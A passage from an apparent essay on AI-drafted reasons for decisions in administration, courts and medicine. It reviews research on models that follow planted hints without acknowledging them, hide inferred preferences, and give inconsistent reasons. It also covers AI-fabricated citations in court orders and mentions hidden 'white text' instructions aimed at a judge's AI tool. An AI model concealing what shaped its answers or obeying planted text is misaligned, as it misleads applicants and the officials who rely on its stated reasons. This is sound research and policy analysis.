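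Young repeated the exercise in 2026 on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged them in about 70 per cent of those cases, with individual models ranging from 40 to 90 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 per cent, almost twice its score in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model explain the gap. A second way of classifying the same answers raised the overall average to 83 per cent. The rates depend a lot on how researchers measure them, but even a model that scores 75 per cent fails to acknowledge the hint in one of every four answers the hint changed.

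How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged a hint that claimed to come from a stolen answer key 79 per cent of the time, an expert's opinion 54 per cent, and a claim that the model itself had chosen the answer earlier 36 per cent. This is a problem for public administration, because the hints that models acknowledged less often are more like what is likely to be on file, such as a colleague's opinion or an earlier decision.

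Young also used a rough keyword search to compare the chain of thought with the final answer. On average, the hint appeared in about 87 per cent of the chains of thought but only 29 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. The person affected by a decision normally receives something like the final answer, so the stated reasons may be much less faithful than the chain of thought behind them.

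The problem persists in newer commercial models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them followed simple hints, often without disclosing it, though how often they did so varied widely.

In an office, a hint may reach the model through a document it retrieves. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, with clues to the answer the user would prefer. Some clues were in the user's message, and others were in emails, notes or similar material returned by a software tool. All 15 models were less likely to record a decision to tailor the answer when the clue came through the tool, even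 when the wording was identical. They were also less likely to record it when they had to infer the preference from raw emails than when a summary stated it. Some answers may have matched the preference by coincidence, so this is weaker evidence of hidden influence than the hint test. Still, a drafting system with access to a manager's emails could infer that the manager wants more refusals and leave no record of that inference.

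### Altering a fact in the case

A refusal often names something the applicant lacks, so the stated reason can be tested by supplying the missing thing and seeing whether the decision changes. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, had to choose between candidates. It explained that it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile did not mention the director's death. When the experimenter added that information, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence, which suggests that the stated reason was a real one in this case.

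Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help an observer to predict what a model will do next. They used 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, including medical diagnoses, predictions of people's income and moral dilemmas. A second model saw the first model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

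gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, it adds 6 of a possible 20 points, a gain of 30 per cent. Actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations helped slightly more than those of other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model's explanations draw partly on information about its own workings.

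But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five models predicting the next answer got it wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, killing the men again. The equivalent in a government office would be a refusal letter citing a policy that the system disregards for another applicant. Someone who reads only one of the two applicants' letters can't detect the inconsistency.

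Contradictions like this also occur without a planted hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites research in which models answered yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?"

### True reasons that give bad advice

A family applying for public housing in the United States has assets over the $100,000 limit and owns a home suitable to live in. Either fact is enough to disqualify it. Google's Gemma-4-12B explained the refusal by citing the assets and the correct regulation, but did not mention the home. A family that followed this explanation would reduce its assets, apply again and be refused because of the home.

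The example comes from *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026), which measures "recourse validity". An explanation has recourse validity if the person could reverse the decision by changing only the facts the explanation cites, without changing the request. The explanation must therefore cite at least one fact from every independent ground for refusal. Lena's case was easier because her bank added all the factors into one score, so a big enough improvement in one could make up for the others.

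Twenty models wrote 141,750 explanations of 420 simulated refusals, which came from seven sets of rules. Three sets covered US food assistance, public housing and student aid, and the other four covered access to computer systems. The rules decided each case and the models only explained the decision, so the experiment tests whether models can explain decisions they did not make, not whether they report their own reasoning faithfully.

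When a refusal had several grounds, the five leading commercial models gave valid recourse 92 to 99 per cent of the time, and the 11 smallest models did so 23 to 70 per cent of the time. With four or more independent grounds, even the leading models averaged only 84 per cent. The measure is generous, because recourse counts as valid if any change to the cited facts would reverse the refusal. When Arunkumar asked 13 of the models to write to the applicant and then applied exactly the changes they proposed, the request succeeded in only 8 to 56 per cent of cases. For the 14 open models that had scored below 90 per cent, an instruction to list every rule behind the refusal raised the share of valid recourse by 14 to 61 percentage points.

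Arunkumar also had three AI models grade a sample of the explanations. They rated 84 to 89 per cent as correct or nearly so, but their ratings were little better than chance at identifying explanations that an applicant could follow and still be refused. When Arunkumar instead asked them whether acting on the explanation would work, the best grader ranked a valid explanation above an invalid one about 97 per cent of the time. A reviewer of a draft refusal should ask the same question, because the housing letter would pass any check of whether its stated reason is true.

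### Models as judges in cases that divided real judges

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) examined how far a good advocate can sway a model that decides legal cases. The study used 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote 1,200 arguments between them, for both sides of every case. Twenty set-ups, mostly models from 2025 with different amounts of reasoning, then acted as judges. Each received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, and named a winner.

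The advocates appeared on either side at random, so each would have won about half the time if the quality of the arguments made no difference. Suttle and Lillis measured the departure from an even split:

persuadability = |wins for advocate 1 − wins for advocate 2| / (2 × number of trials)

An advocate who wins 75 trials out of 100 gives a score of 0.25. The stronger advocate won 58 to 71 per cent of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and just over 90 per cent of the time.

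Some of this is desirable, since a judge whom no argument can move is not giving the parties a hearing. The effect of changing the order in which the two sides appeared is much harder to defend. It reversed the result in 11 per cent of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a large reasoning allowance, and 58 per cent for a small GPT-5 model with minimal reasoning. Random variation probably explains only part of this. When given no arguments, Claude with the same reasoning allowance reached its usual result in a case 97 per cent of the time, though the comparison is imperfect because it had less to consider.

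No legal system treats the order of the arguments as a reason for deciding a case. If the order changed the result, a judgment that gives only legal grounds is unfaithful, however good those grounds are. Suttle and Lillis did not check whether the order ever appeared in the models' explanations, but they noticed that a model's chosen winner occasionally contradicted the reasoning it had just written.

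### Good reasoning and correct predictions in Strasbourg

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to decide recent European Court of Human Rights cases about freedom of expression. For 22 cases, three senior law students rated from one to five how fully its reasoning dealt with each of the Court's four steps: whether the state interfered with the right, whether the interference was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary.

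The reasoning scored fairly well, averaging 3.95 without guidance and 4.45 when the prompt included an expert's description of the steps. But GPT-5.4 predicted the Court's decision correctly in only 82 per cent of cases without guidance and 77 per cent with it. Answering "violation" every time would also have scored 77 per cent. Only about five of the 22 cases ended without a violation, so this is a small test of whether the model can recognise such cases. The reasoning scored about as well when the prediction was wrong (4.20 on average) as when it was right (4.27), and its quality had almost no correlation with accuracy (r = 0.08).

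In a case about a restriction on printouts and photocopies sent to prisoners in Turkey, the model analysed at length whether the restriction was lawful. It concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" a finding of unlawfulness. A firm finding would have settled the case, but the model went on to the next step as if the question were still open. The Court accepted that the restriction was lawful, partly because the parties had not disputed it, which was information the model did not have. The Court then found the restriction proportionate, given how hard it would be for prison staff to check large numbers of loose pages.

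Raina and colleagues could not compare these judgments with the model's full reasoning. OpenAI charged them for an average of between 1,700 and 3,500 reasoning tokens per case, but supplied at most a short summary, which was often blank. A court or department using such a model could not put the model's full chain of thought on file.

### Whether an unfaithful explanation can still be a reason

On one reading of these results, a text that misreports what produced a decision cannot be the reason for it. The law generally expects an official's stated reasons to be genuine. But even the most faithful model in Young's study left the hint out of its chain of thought one time in ten, and the keyword search found the hint in only about one in twenty of its final answers.

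Under the other interpretation, readers can check a justification on its merits, wherever it came from. Guessing a theorem before proving it doesn't make the proof less valid. Anyone with the file can check whether the housing applicants' assets exceed $100,000.

People who take this second view can also point out that human judges would do badly in similar tests. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes research showing that an asylum seeker's chance of success varied enormously with the judge, the date and the location of the court. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) cites studies showing that a defendant's ethnicity and gender can influence judicial decisions. Judges would be unlikely to give the date or a defendant's ethnicity as a ground for their decision. This evidence is indirect, because neither source compares written judgments with what influenced the judges. A strict judge and a lenient one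 may reach different decisions and each report their own reasoning honestly. The stockings experiment did compare people's explanations with a known influence, but its subjects were shoppers rather than judges.

The second reading is persuasive when the rules allow only one answer and the file shows which one, provided somebody checks for mistakes and catches them. It is much weaker when a competent lawyer could justify either outcome. In the appeals that Suttle and Lillis used, real judges had written reasoned opinions on both sides, so checking a model's judgment on its merits would not reveal that the order of the arguments had determined the outcome. Whether a visa applicant will go home when her permit expires can also be argued either way. She depends on the decider to have weighed her evidence, and a well-argued refusal gives her little assurance of that if the same system would have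 approved her application with the documents in a different order.

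## The view that an accountable person may adopt AI-drafted reasons, in courts and legal practice

On the adoption view, an official may have a language model write every sentence of the reasons for a decision. The draft becomes the official's own reasons once he or she has checked and accepted it, and the official is then as responsible for it as if no machine had been involved. A visa applicant whose evidence could support either result wants to know that somebody weighed it, and on this view the official who signs the decision can give her that assurance.

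This view combines requirements from the other three. The text must be adequate, a person must have thought about the case, and that person must really accept the reasons. It differs from Pasquale's view mainly in timing, because the person can start thinking about the case from a finished draft.

### What counts as adoption

Courts worked out much of the answer before language models existed, in cases about judges who copied from lawyers. In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), a trial judge had found a hospital and its staff liable for brain damage a baby suffered at birth. He had taken 321 of his judgment's 368 paragraphs almost word for word from the submissions of the family's lawyers. The Supreme Court of Canada disapproved of the copying but would not set the judgment aside for that reason alone. Courts presume that judges do their job, so a challenger must show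 that a reasonable person would conclude the judge had not put his mind to the issues. This judge had rejected some of the family's arguments, which suggested that he had considered the issues himself.

The English Court of Appeal reached a similar result that year in *Crinion v IG Markets*, where about 94 per cent of the words in the judgment under appeal came from the winning side's barrister. Sir Stephen Sedley said that information technology had made such copying "seductively easy" and also "embarrassingly easy" to demonstrate. Copying is no longer easy to demonstrate when a language model wrote the draft, because nobody outside the judge's office has the original to compare with the judgment.

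The losing side in those cases had at least seen the copied text in advance and had a chance to answer it. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025), guidelines for American judges, warns that a judge who takes information or analysis from AI may rely on material the parties never had a chance to rebut. Checking the draft for accuracy does not solve this problem. If a model supplies a new argument that decides the case, the judge should let the parties address it, even if the argument is correct.

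To adopt an AI draft, the signer has to compare it with the evidence and the cited law, agree with both the conclusion and the reasons given for it, and have the time and authority to reject it. A judge who corrects every citation but has no opinion on who should win has not adopted the draft, and neither has one who is sure of the result but never reads the reasons.

### Judge Wingate's restraining order

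In June 2025 a group of teachers, students, parents and organisations sued to block a Mississippi law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and colleges. On 20 July Henry Wingate, a federal judge with almost 40 years on the bench, issued a temporary restraining order to briefly pause the law while the court prepared to consider the case further.

According to Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and listed two officials as defendants in roles in which nobody had sued them. It stated, without evidence, that the law had already led three institutions to cancel DEI programmes. It attributed to the law four phrases that do not appear in it, including "critical race theory". It also relied on declarations from four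 people who, in the appeal court's words, "may not even exist".

The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate's court replaced the order on the public docket, the official list of documents in a case, with a corrected version still dated 20 July. The state asked the court to restore the original as a superseded order. The ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reported that Wingate refused, calling the errors clerical and saying that "no further explanation is warranted".

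The corrected order still cited a 1974 appeal decision, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, that does not exist. The news outlet Mississippi Today looked for it that July and could not find it, according to News From The States. The citation was still in the order when the appeal judges heard the case.

Wingate gave an explanation only after Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask about AI. In a letter of 21 October, he disclosed that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket (Wingate, 2025). Somebody then posted an early draft that had skipped the usual reviews, which Wingate attributed to "a lapse in human oversight". He wrote that he had removed the order so that nobody would cite it in future, and that the docket recorded the replacement. The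 appeal judges, however, considered the replacement unexplained and backdated, and thought themselves "lucky" that the state had attached a copy of the original to a later motion.

Wingate also wrote that by "clerical" he meant that the mistakes came from a failure to confirm certain information and did not affect the core legal reasoning or the result. It is hard to accept that this is true of every mistake. Somebody asking a court to block a law urgently normally has to show that it will cause serious harm before the case is decided, and the three institutions' supposed cancellations looked like evidence of harm. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that a judge at the appeal hearing asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision, and nobody could tell from the order itself.

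On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit appeal court set aside Wingate's preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order he had issued later in the case, and sent the case to a different judge. The majority's reasons were the fabrications in the first restraining order, the non-existent case in the corrected one, and what it considered misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. Judge Jerry Smith called the proceedings "a botch job" (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). He also wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law for policy reasons. Judge Catharina Haynes agreed with the result but joined only the final paragraph of Smith's opinion. The panel did not decide whether the challenged law was constitutional.

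The court imposed no sanction on Wingate. The plaintiffs lost their injunction, and Mississippi could enforce the law again while the case continued. The plaintiffs might have lost the injunction anyway because of the misreadings of precedent, but they also bore the consequences of the fabrications, though they had no part in the failure to check for them.

Wingate's new procedure requires a second clerk to review every draft independently. His staff must also print every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final version. The procedure would have exposed *Cousins* immediately, but it would be less likely to catch invented plaintiffs or a misquoted statute unless the second clerk also checked the draft against the case file. Even if the clerks make a draft accurate, Wingate must still decide for himself whether he agrees with it.

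### An intern's research and a lawyer's draft order

Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had a similar problem with an opinion he issued on 30 June 2025. In it, he refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders who accused the drug company CorMedix of misleading them. According to a letter from Grassley, the opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they denied making and quotations to decisions that did not contain them, and it said other judges had refused to dismiss claims that those judges had dismissed.

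Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, and that staff had then posted an early draft by mistake. He had banned generative AI verbally and has since put the ban in writing. In late August he issued a corrected opinion that reached the same result, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. In a footnote, he admitted that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", but did not mention AI.

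By both judges' accounts, the draft went out before their normal review had taken place, which differs from the usual picture of a tired signer who trusts a machine. The Washington Times (2025) reported that both judges had signed the rulings. The cases are therefore stronger evidence that a judge's name on a document does not prove that any review took place than they are evidence about whether careful review works.

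A Georgia divorce case shows how fabricated law can enter a judge's order through a lawyer's draft. American trial judges often sign orders drafted by one side's lawyer. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a woman asked a trial judge to reopen her divorce because, she argued, she had never received proper notice of the case. The judge refused in an order that the husband's lawyer had apparently prepared and that relied on two non-existent cases. On appeal, the same lawyer filed a brief with many more false or irrelevant citations. The Georgia Court of Appeals thought AI had probably produced them. It set the order aside, sent the case back for a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500. Judges have reason to check a lawyer's draft more closely than a clerk's, because the lawyer has an incentive to make it one-sided.

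### Repairing a defective judgment

A judge who discovers the problem early can withdraw the judgment and write another, as Neals did. This is quick and spares the parties an appeal. But the judge has already publicly committed to an answer, so the losing side may suspect that the judge wrote the new reasons to fit it. Similar doubts can arise when a court lets an agency that gave inadequate reasons make a new decision, as the US Supreme Court did in the DACA case.

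Setting the order aside for a new hearing, as in Georgia, gives the losing side another chance to argue, but usually before the same court. Sending the case to a different judge removes the suspicion, but it causes delay and loses whatever the first judge had learned about the case. The Fifth Circuit rarely uses this power.

An appeal court could also let the judgment stand, as Colombia's Constitutional Court did for a judge who had reached his decision before consulting ChatGPT. This is sensible if real cases establish the point that a false citation was used to support. But if the fabricated material concerns the facts, or is the only authority for a disputed step, an appeal court that upholds the judgment is guessing what the judge would have decided without it.

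Whatever the remedy, the court should keep the original decision on the public record and mark it as withdrawn. Both American judges removed their original decisions from the record so that nobody would rely on them, although their clerks' offices kept copies. A clear label would have served the same purpose without making an appeal court depend on what the other side had saved. Wingate pointed out that no policy required such a label.

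### Uses that judges disclosed or tested

In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), the British tax judge Christopher McNall chose to disclose in his decision that he had used AI. He was deciding an application about the disclosure of documents in a tax dispute. He used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the papers, treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did not use AI for legal research. He explained that the application suited this approach because he was deciding it on written submissions and did not have to judge the honesty of any witnesses. He also stated that he had evaluated the arguments himself.

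The parties in *Evans* could therefore compare the judge's summary of their submissions with what they had written, and complain if it left out their best point. McNall's statement that he had done the evaluating himself is harder to check, but it is still more useful than a signature alone because it commits him to a specific account of what he did.

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, tested how much time AI might save. After releasing a 130-page ruling he had written in the traditional way, he had an AI tool draft findings of fact from the public documents in the case. His own ruling had taken ten months, and he estimated that with the tool he could have drafted, checked and released a ruling in two months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025).

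Eight months is a long time for people waiting for a judgment, so the possible saving matters. But the estimate comes from one case, and Rodriguez ran the test after he had finished. He already knew which facts mattered, so he could probably spot an omission much faster than a judge seeing the evidence for the first time. The test also doesn't show whether he would have reached the same findings if he had started from the tool's draft.

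Rodriguez lets his staff use AI, but he must approve each new tool, and staff must run AI-generated work through Microsoft Word's editing features and check it in a legal database. Allison Goddard, a magistrate judge in California who uses AI for first drafts of some orders, thinks judges should assume that new interns learned to write with it. A spoken ban like the one Neals had may not stop them from using AI.

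Judges who disclose that they use AI can be criticized for it. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, reviewing a ruling by Rodriguez on Texas election law, noted that he had told the *Wall Street Journal* about using AI in an election case. Judge Edith Jones was not sure that it was the same case, but she warned against letting the public think that "federal judges outsource our judgment to AI tools" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI*, 2026). Judges who read that may well decide it is safer not to disclose their own use of AI.

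*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), which Rodriguez co-wrote, surveyed a random sample of federal judges. About a third of the judges allowed AI in their chambers and nearly a quarter had no official policy, according to Thomsen's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*. About 61 per cent had not been offered AI training or did not know of an offer.

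### Why a brief differs from a judgment

A lawyer who files a brief argues for a client and does not have to believe that the client should win. The brief only needs real cases, supported facts and a respectable argument, so a lawyer can adopt an AI draft largely by verifying it. Before adopting a draft, a judge must also consider the other side's objections and conclude that the draft's argument is the better one.

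Another difference is that an opponent with every reason to find mistakes reads a brief before the court acts on it. A judgment takes effect when the court issues it, and the losing side then has to ask for a correction or appeal. Mississippi's lawyers found Wingate's errors within two days, but he had already blocked the law.

This is why lawyers' rules on AI, which are mostly about verification, would not be enough for judges. Strict verification would have caught nearly everything wrong with the first Mississippi order, but it would miss a draft that cites real cases accurately and gives one side's evidence less weight than the judge would have.

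Evidence is different because its value depends on who produced it. A witness statement is supposed to contain the witness's own recollection, and an AI system that improves the wording may change that recollection. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, recommended that witnesses and experts declare AI use in preparing their statements and reports.

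### What the rules require

The US federal courts sent interim guidance on AI to all their judges and staff on 31 July 2025, a few weeks after the two flawed orders. According to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), the courts had still not published it in September 2026, and the head of their AI task force expected further guidance within a year. The public knows the contents of the interim guidance mainly from a letter to Grassley by the director of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025). It cautions judges against delegating core functions, such as deciding cases, to AI and recommends extreme caution if they use AI on new legal questions. Because these are recommendations, ignoring them does not automatically make a judge's decision invalid.

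In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) makes judges personally responsible for everything issued in their name and advises against using AI for legal research or analysis. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *Updated Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders*, the judiciary's guidance also warns of "white text", hidden wording that a computer can read but a person cannot. A party could use white text to put instructions to a judge's AI tool in a document. A judge who relied on the tool's summary might then adopt reasoning that the party had planted.

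The second document is a position statement of October 2026 by Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that it bars AI from determining outcomes or displacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Judges may use only approved tools, with web access disabled. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that they must also review, verify and approve every AI output they use in judicial work. The ban on displacing a judge's reasoning comes closest to the full idea of adoption, because a judge could verify every sentence of a draft and still leave the reasoning to AI. Quebec's guidelines are stricter, since they tell judges not to let AI formulate their reasons.

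The main rule for American lawyers in federal civil cases, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, is older than language models. It requires a lawyer to sign each filing, and the signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts. In 1989 the US Supreme Court called this a "personal, nondelegable responsibility". The Fifth Circuit took a similar approach in 2026 when it fined a lawyer $2,500 for an AI-drafted brief she had not verified and for evasive answers about it. The court thought its existing powers were enough without a special AI rule, according to 1910 and Beyond's *26-05*.

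The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) applies lawyers' existing ethical duties to generative AI. The opinion is advisory because the association does not license lawyers, but state regulators often follow its opinions. How much a lawyer must check the output depends on the tool and the task, so a brainstormed list of ideas needs less checking than a brief.

The English High Court dealt with two cases together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). In one, a barrister's written arguments in a homelessness case cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited were fictitious. The solicitor had not used AI himself, but the court held that the duty to check also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. It referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that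 the worst cases could lead to contempt proceedings or a police investigation.

Canada's Federal Court goes further by requiring disclosure. In *Hussein v. Canada* (2025), an immigration lawyer relied on non-existent cases from an AI research tool and did not make the declaration of AI use that the court's practice notice requires. The judge accepted that lawyers may use such tools if they declare it and a human verifies the output.

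| Rule | What someone must check | Who must check it | Whether AI use must be disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US courts' interim guidance (2025) | All AI-generated content, independently (a recommendation) | The judge or staff member using it; those who approve its use are also accountable | No, but users should consider whether and to whom to disclose it |
| England and Wales, guidance (2025) and position statement (2026) | Every AI output used in judicial work | The responsible judge | No general duty to describe preparatory work |
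| Rule 11 | That the legal arguments are warranted and the facts have, or are likely to have, evidence behind them | The lawyer who signs, or a litigant without a lawyer | No, though some individual judges require it |
| ABA *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) | Output to a degree that suits the task; in court papers, the citations and the analysis | The lawyer using the tool, with managers supervising | To a court if its rules require it; to clients in some situations |
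| *Ayinde* (2025) | AI legal research, against authoritative sources | Any lawyer who uses it or relies on another person's use of it | The judgment imposes no such duty |
| *Hussein* (2025) and the Federal Court's notice | AI output in court documents | The lawyer | Yes, by a declaration in the document |

Judges mostly have weaker duties to disclose AI use than Canadian immigration lawyers do, even though a judge's reasons bind people and a lawyer's brief does not. There is some logic to this, since courts have never asked judges to list what their clerks contributed, and a disclosure notice on every judgment could invite pointless appeals. But an opponent can test a lawyer's brief without a declaration, while a losing party has no other way to learn that a model drafted the judgment. A paragraph like McNall's in *Evans* would be a modest requirement for any judge who uses AI to summarise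 the evidence or draft the reasons.

### An arbitrator accused of using ChatGPT

Adoption is hardest to challenge in arbitration, where the parties have given up most rights of appeal. John LaPaglia, a customer of the video game company Valve, lost an arbitration over the prices on its online shop, Steam. In April 2025 he asked a federal court in California to set the award aside, alleging in *LaPaglia v. Valve* that the arbitrator had handed the decision to ChatGPT.

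LaPaglia's evidence was circumstantial. According to the petition, the arbitrator had told the lawyers about using ChatGPT to write a short article, and had wanted to finish the case before a trip to the Galápagos. The award came about two weeks after the last written arguments and allegedly included facts that were not in evidence. LaPaglia's lawyers had also shown ChatGPT a passage and asked whether AI had written it. ChatGPT's answer is very weak evidence, because language models are unreliable at recognising AI-written text. The invented facts would be much stronger evidence, if LaPaglia could establish them.

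American courts cannot normally set an award aside because the arbitrator got the law or the facts wrong. LaPaglia therefore argued that the arbitrator had exceeded his powers, since the parties had agreed to a decision by a human being. The Quebec care providers' case was easier because the award there relied on authorities that did not exist, which anyone could check. LaPaglia had to prove who had decided the case, which was harder because an arbitrator who had read ChatGPT's draft carefully and agreed with it could have issued the same award.

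## Medicine: who must justify a treatment or a refusal to pay for it

A doctor must explain the options and risks to a patient before treatment and keep a record that justifies the care. A health insurer that refuses to pay must give its reasons. Different people enforce these duties, so an AI draft that satisfies one duty may not satisfy another.

### Explaining the options to the patient

Nadine Montgomery, who has diabetes, gave birth at a hospital in Lanarkshire, Scotland, in October 1999. Women with diabetes are more likely to have large babies, and she faced a 9 to 10 per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal delivery. Her doctor did not tell her about this risk. According to LAG's case summary, *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, the doctor believed most women who heard about it would choose a caesarean, which she thought was not in their interests.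 The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with serious disabilities.

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternative treatments. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment*, a percentage cannot determine whether a risk is material, and the doctor must have a dialogue with the patient.

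The patient enforces this duty by suing for damages. *A reasonable patient* (Gilmartin, 2015) puts Montgomery's award at £5.25 million. But a patient has to show that a proper explanation would have changed her choice and avoided the injury. A doctor who explains nothing but has good results will therefore seldom face a claim, though a professional regulator can still act. American law varies by state, and many states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would disclose, rather than what a reasonable patient would want to know.

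A language model can write a clear account of the risks of a vaginal delivery for a woman with diabetes, and it could answer her questions at hours when her doctor probably would not. But the second half of the test requires the doctor to consider what matters to this patient, and a standard list of risks does not show that the doctor has done so. A very long list is no safer, because the court warned doctors against bombarding patients with technical information.

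### Notes that a doctor signs but did not write

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which record a consultation, transcribe it and have a language model draft the clinical note. The doctor is supposed to correct the draft and sign it.

The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, requires records to be clear, accurate, contemporaneous and legible. Its code, *Good medical practice*, expects them to cover the relevant findings, the decisions made and the information the doctor shared with the patient. These standards apply to the finished record whether a doctor or an AI drafted it. In the United States, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the licensing authorities, advised in 2024 that doctors remain responsible for how they use AI. It warned that a doctor who follows an AI recommendation without a rationale may fall below the standard of care even if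 the patient does well.

Regulators enforce the duty to keep records, and American insurers can refuse to pay for care that the record does not support. Patients cannot normally sue over a bad note alone, but they depend on the notes if they sue over something else. A scribe might add "risks and alternatives discussed" because most notes of that kind contain it, and the doctor might sign without noticing. In a case like Montgomery's, the hospital would then have written evidence of a conversation that never took place.

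In 2025 Elham Asgari and colleagues measured how often language models invent sentences like this. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in notes the models had drafted and found that about 1.5 per cent contained something the consultation did not support. They judged that 44 per cent of those errors could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. If the errors fell at random, about half of all 50-sentence notes would contain at least one. The drafts also left out about 3.5 per cent of what was in the transcripts.

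These figures are for drafts, and the number of errors left in signed notes depends on how well doctors check them. Omissions are probably the more dangerous kind of error, because a doctor may notice an examination she did not perform, but nothing in the draft will remind her of a symptom that the patient mentioned and the model left out.

### Software that a doctor can check

American device law makes the clinician's ability to check a recommendation part of a legal test. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device, and can require evidence that it is safe and effective before a company sells it. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

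1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

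The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), is not binding. It recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it is based on and how well it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the output show how the software applied its logic to the patient and flag any missing information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. The FDA also notes that urgency worsens automation bias.

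Many language models could meet the first three criteria. The FDA does not intend to police a model that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report, with a diagnosis based on clinical guidelines, provided a professional reviews and finalises the report. A model that analysed the scan itself would be a regulated device. The FDA also does not intend to police software that recommends only one treatment, if only one is clinically appropriate.

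The fourth criterion is harder to meet. The developer of a general-purpose model can say little about whether its training data resemble a particular hospital's patients. The case for meeting the criterion is much stronger when the model quotes a named guideline and sets the patient's test results beside each requirement than when it produces only a confident paragraph, because the doctor can open the guideline. Even then, the doctor may not be reviewing the real basis for the model's answer. An earlier doctor's guess in the notes could influence the model without appearing in its explanation, much as the planted hints did.

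The exemption also depends on what the developer intends the software to do, so the software does not become a device just because a doctor accepts every recommendation unread. Congress in effect replaced the FDA's review of the product with the doctor's opportunity to check its recommendations, and the exemption includes no way to find out whether doctors do check. In experiments, some doctors followed AI advice even when it was wrong.

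### When an insurer refuses to pay

An insurer's refusal to pay resembles an official's decision much more than a treatment recommendation does. Federal rules for American employer health plans require a refusal notice to give specific reasons and the plan terms behind them. If the insurer says care is not medically necessary, it must explain the clinical judgement as it applies to the patient, or offer to do so free of charge. Patients can appeal to the insurer, then usually to an independent reviewer, and can eventually go to court.

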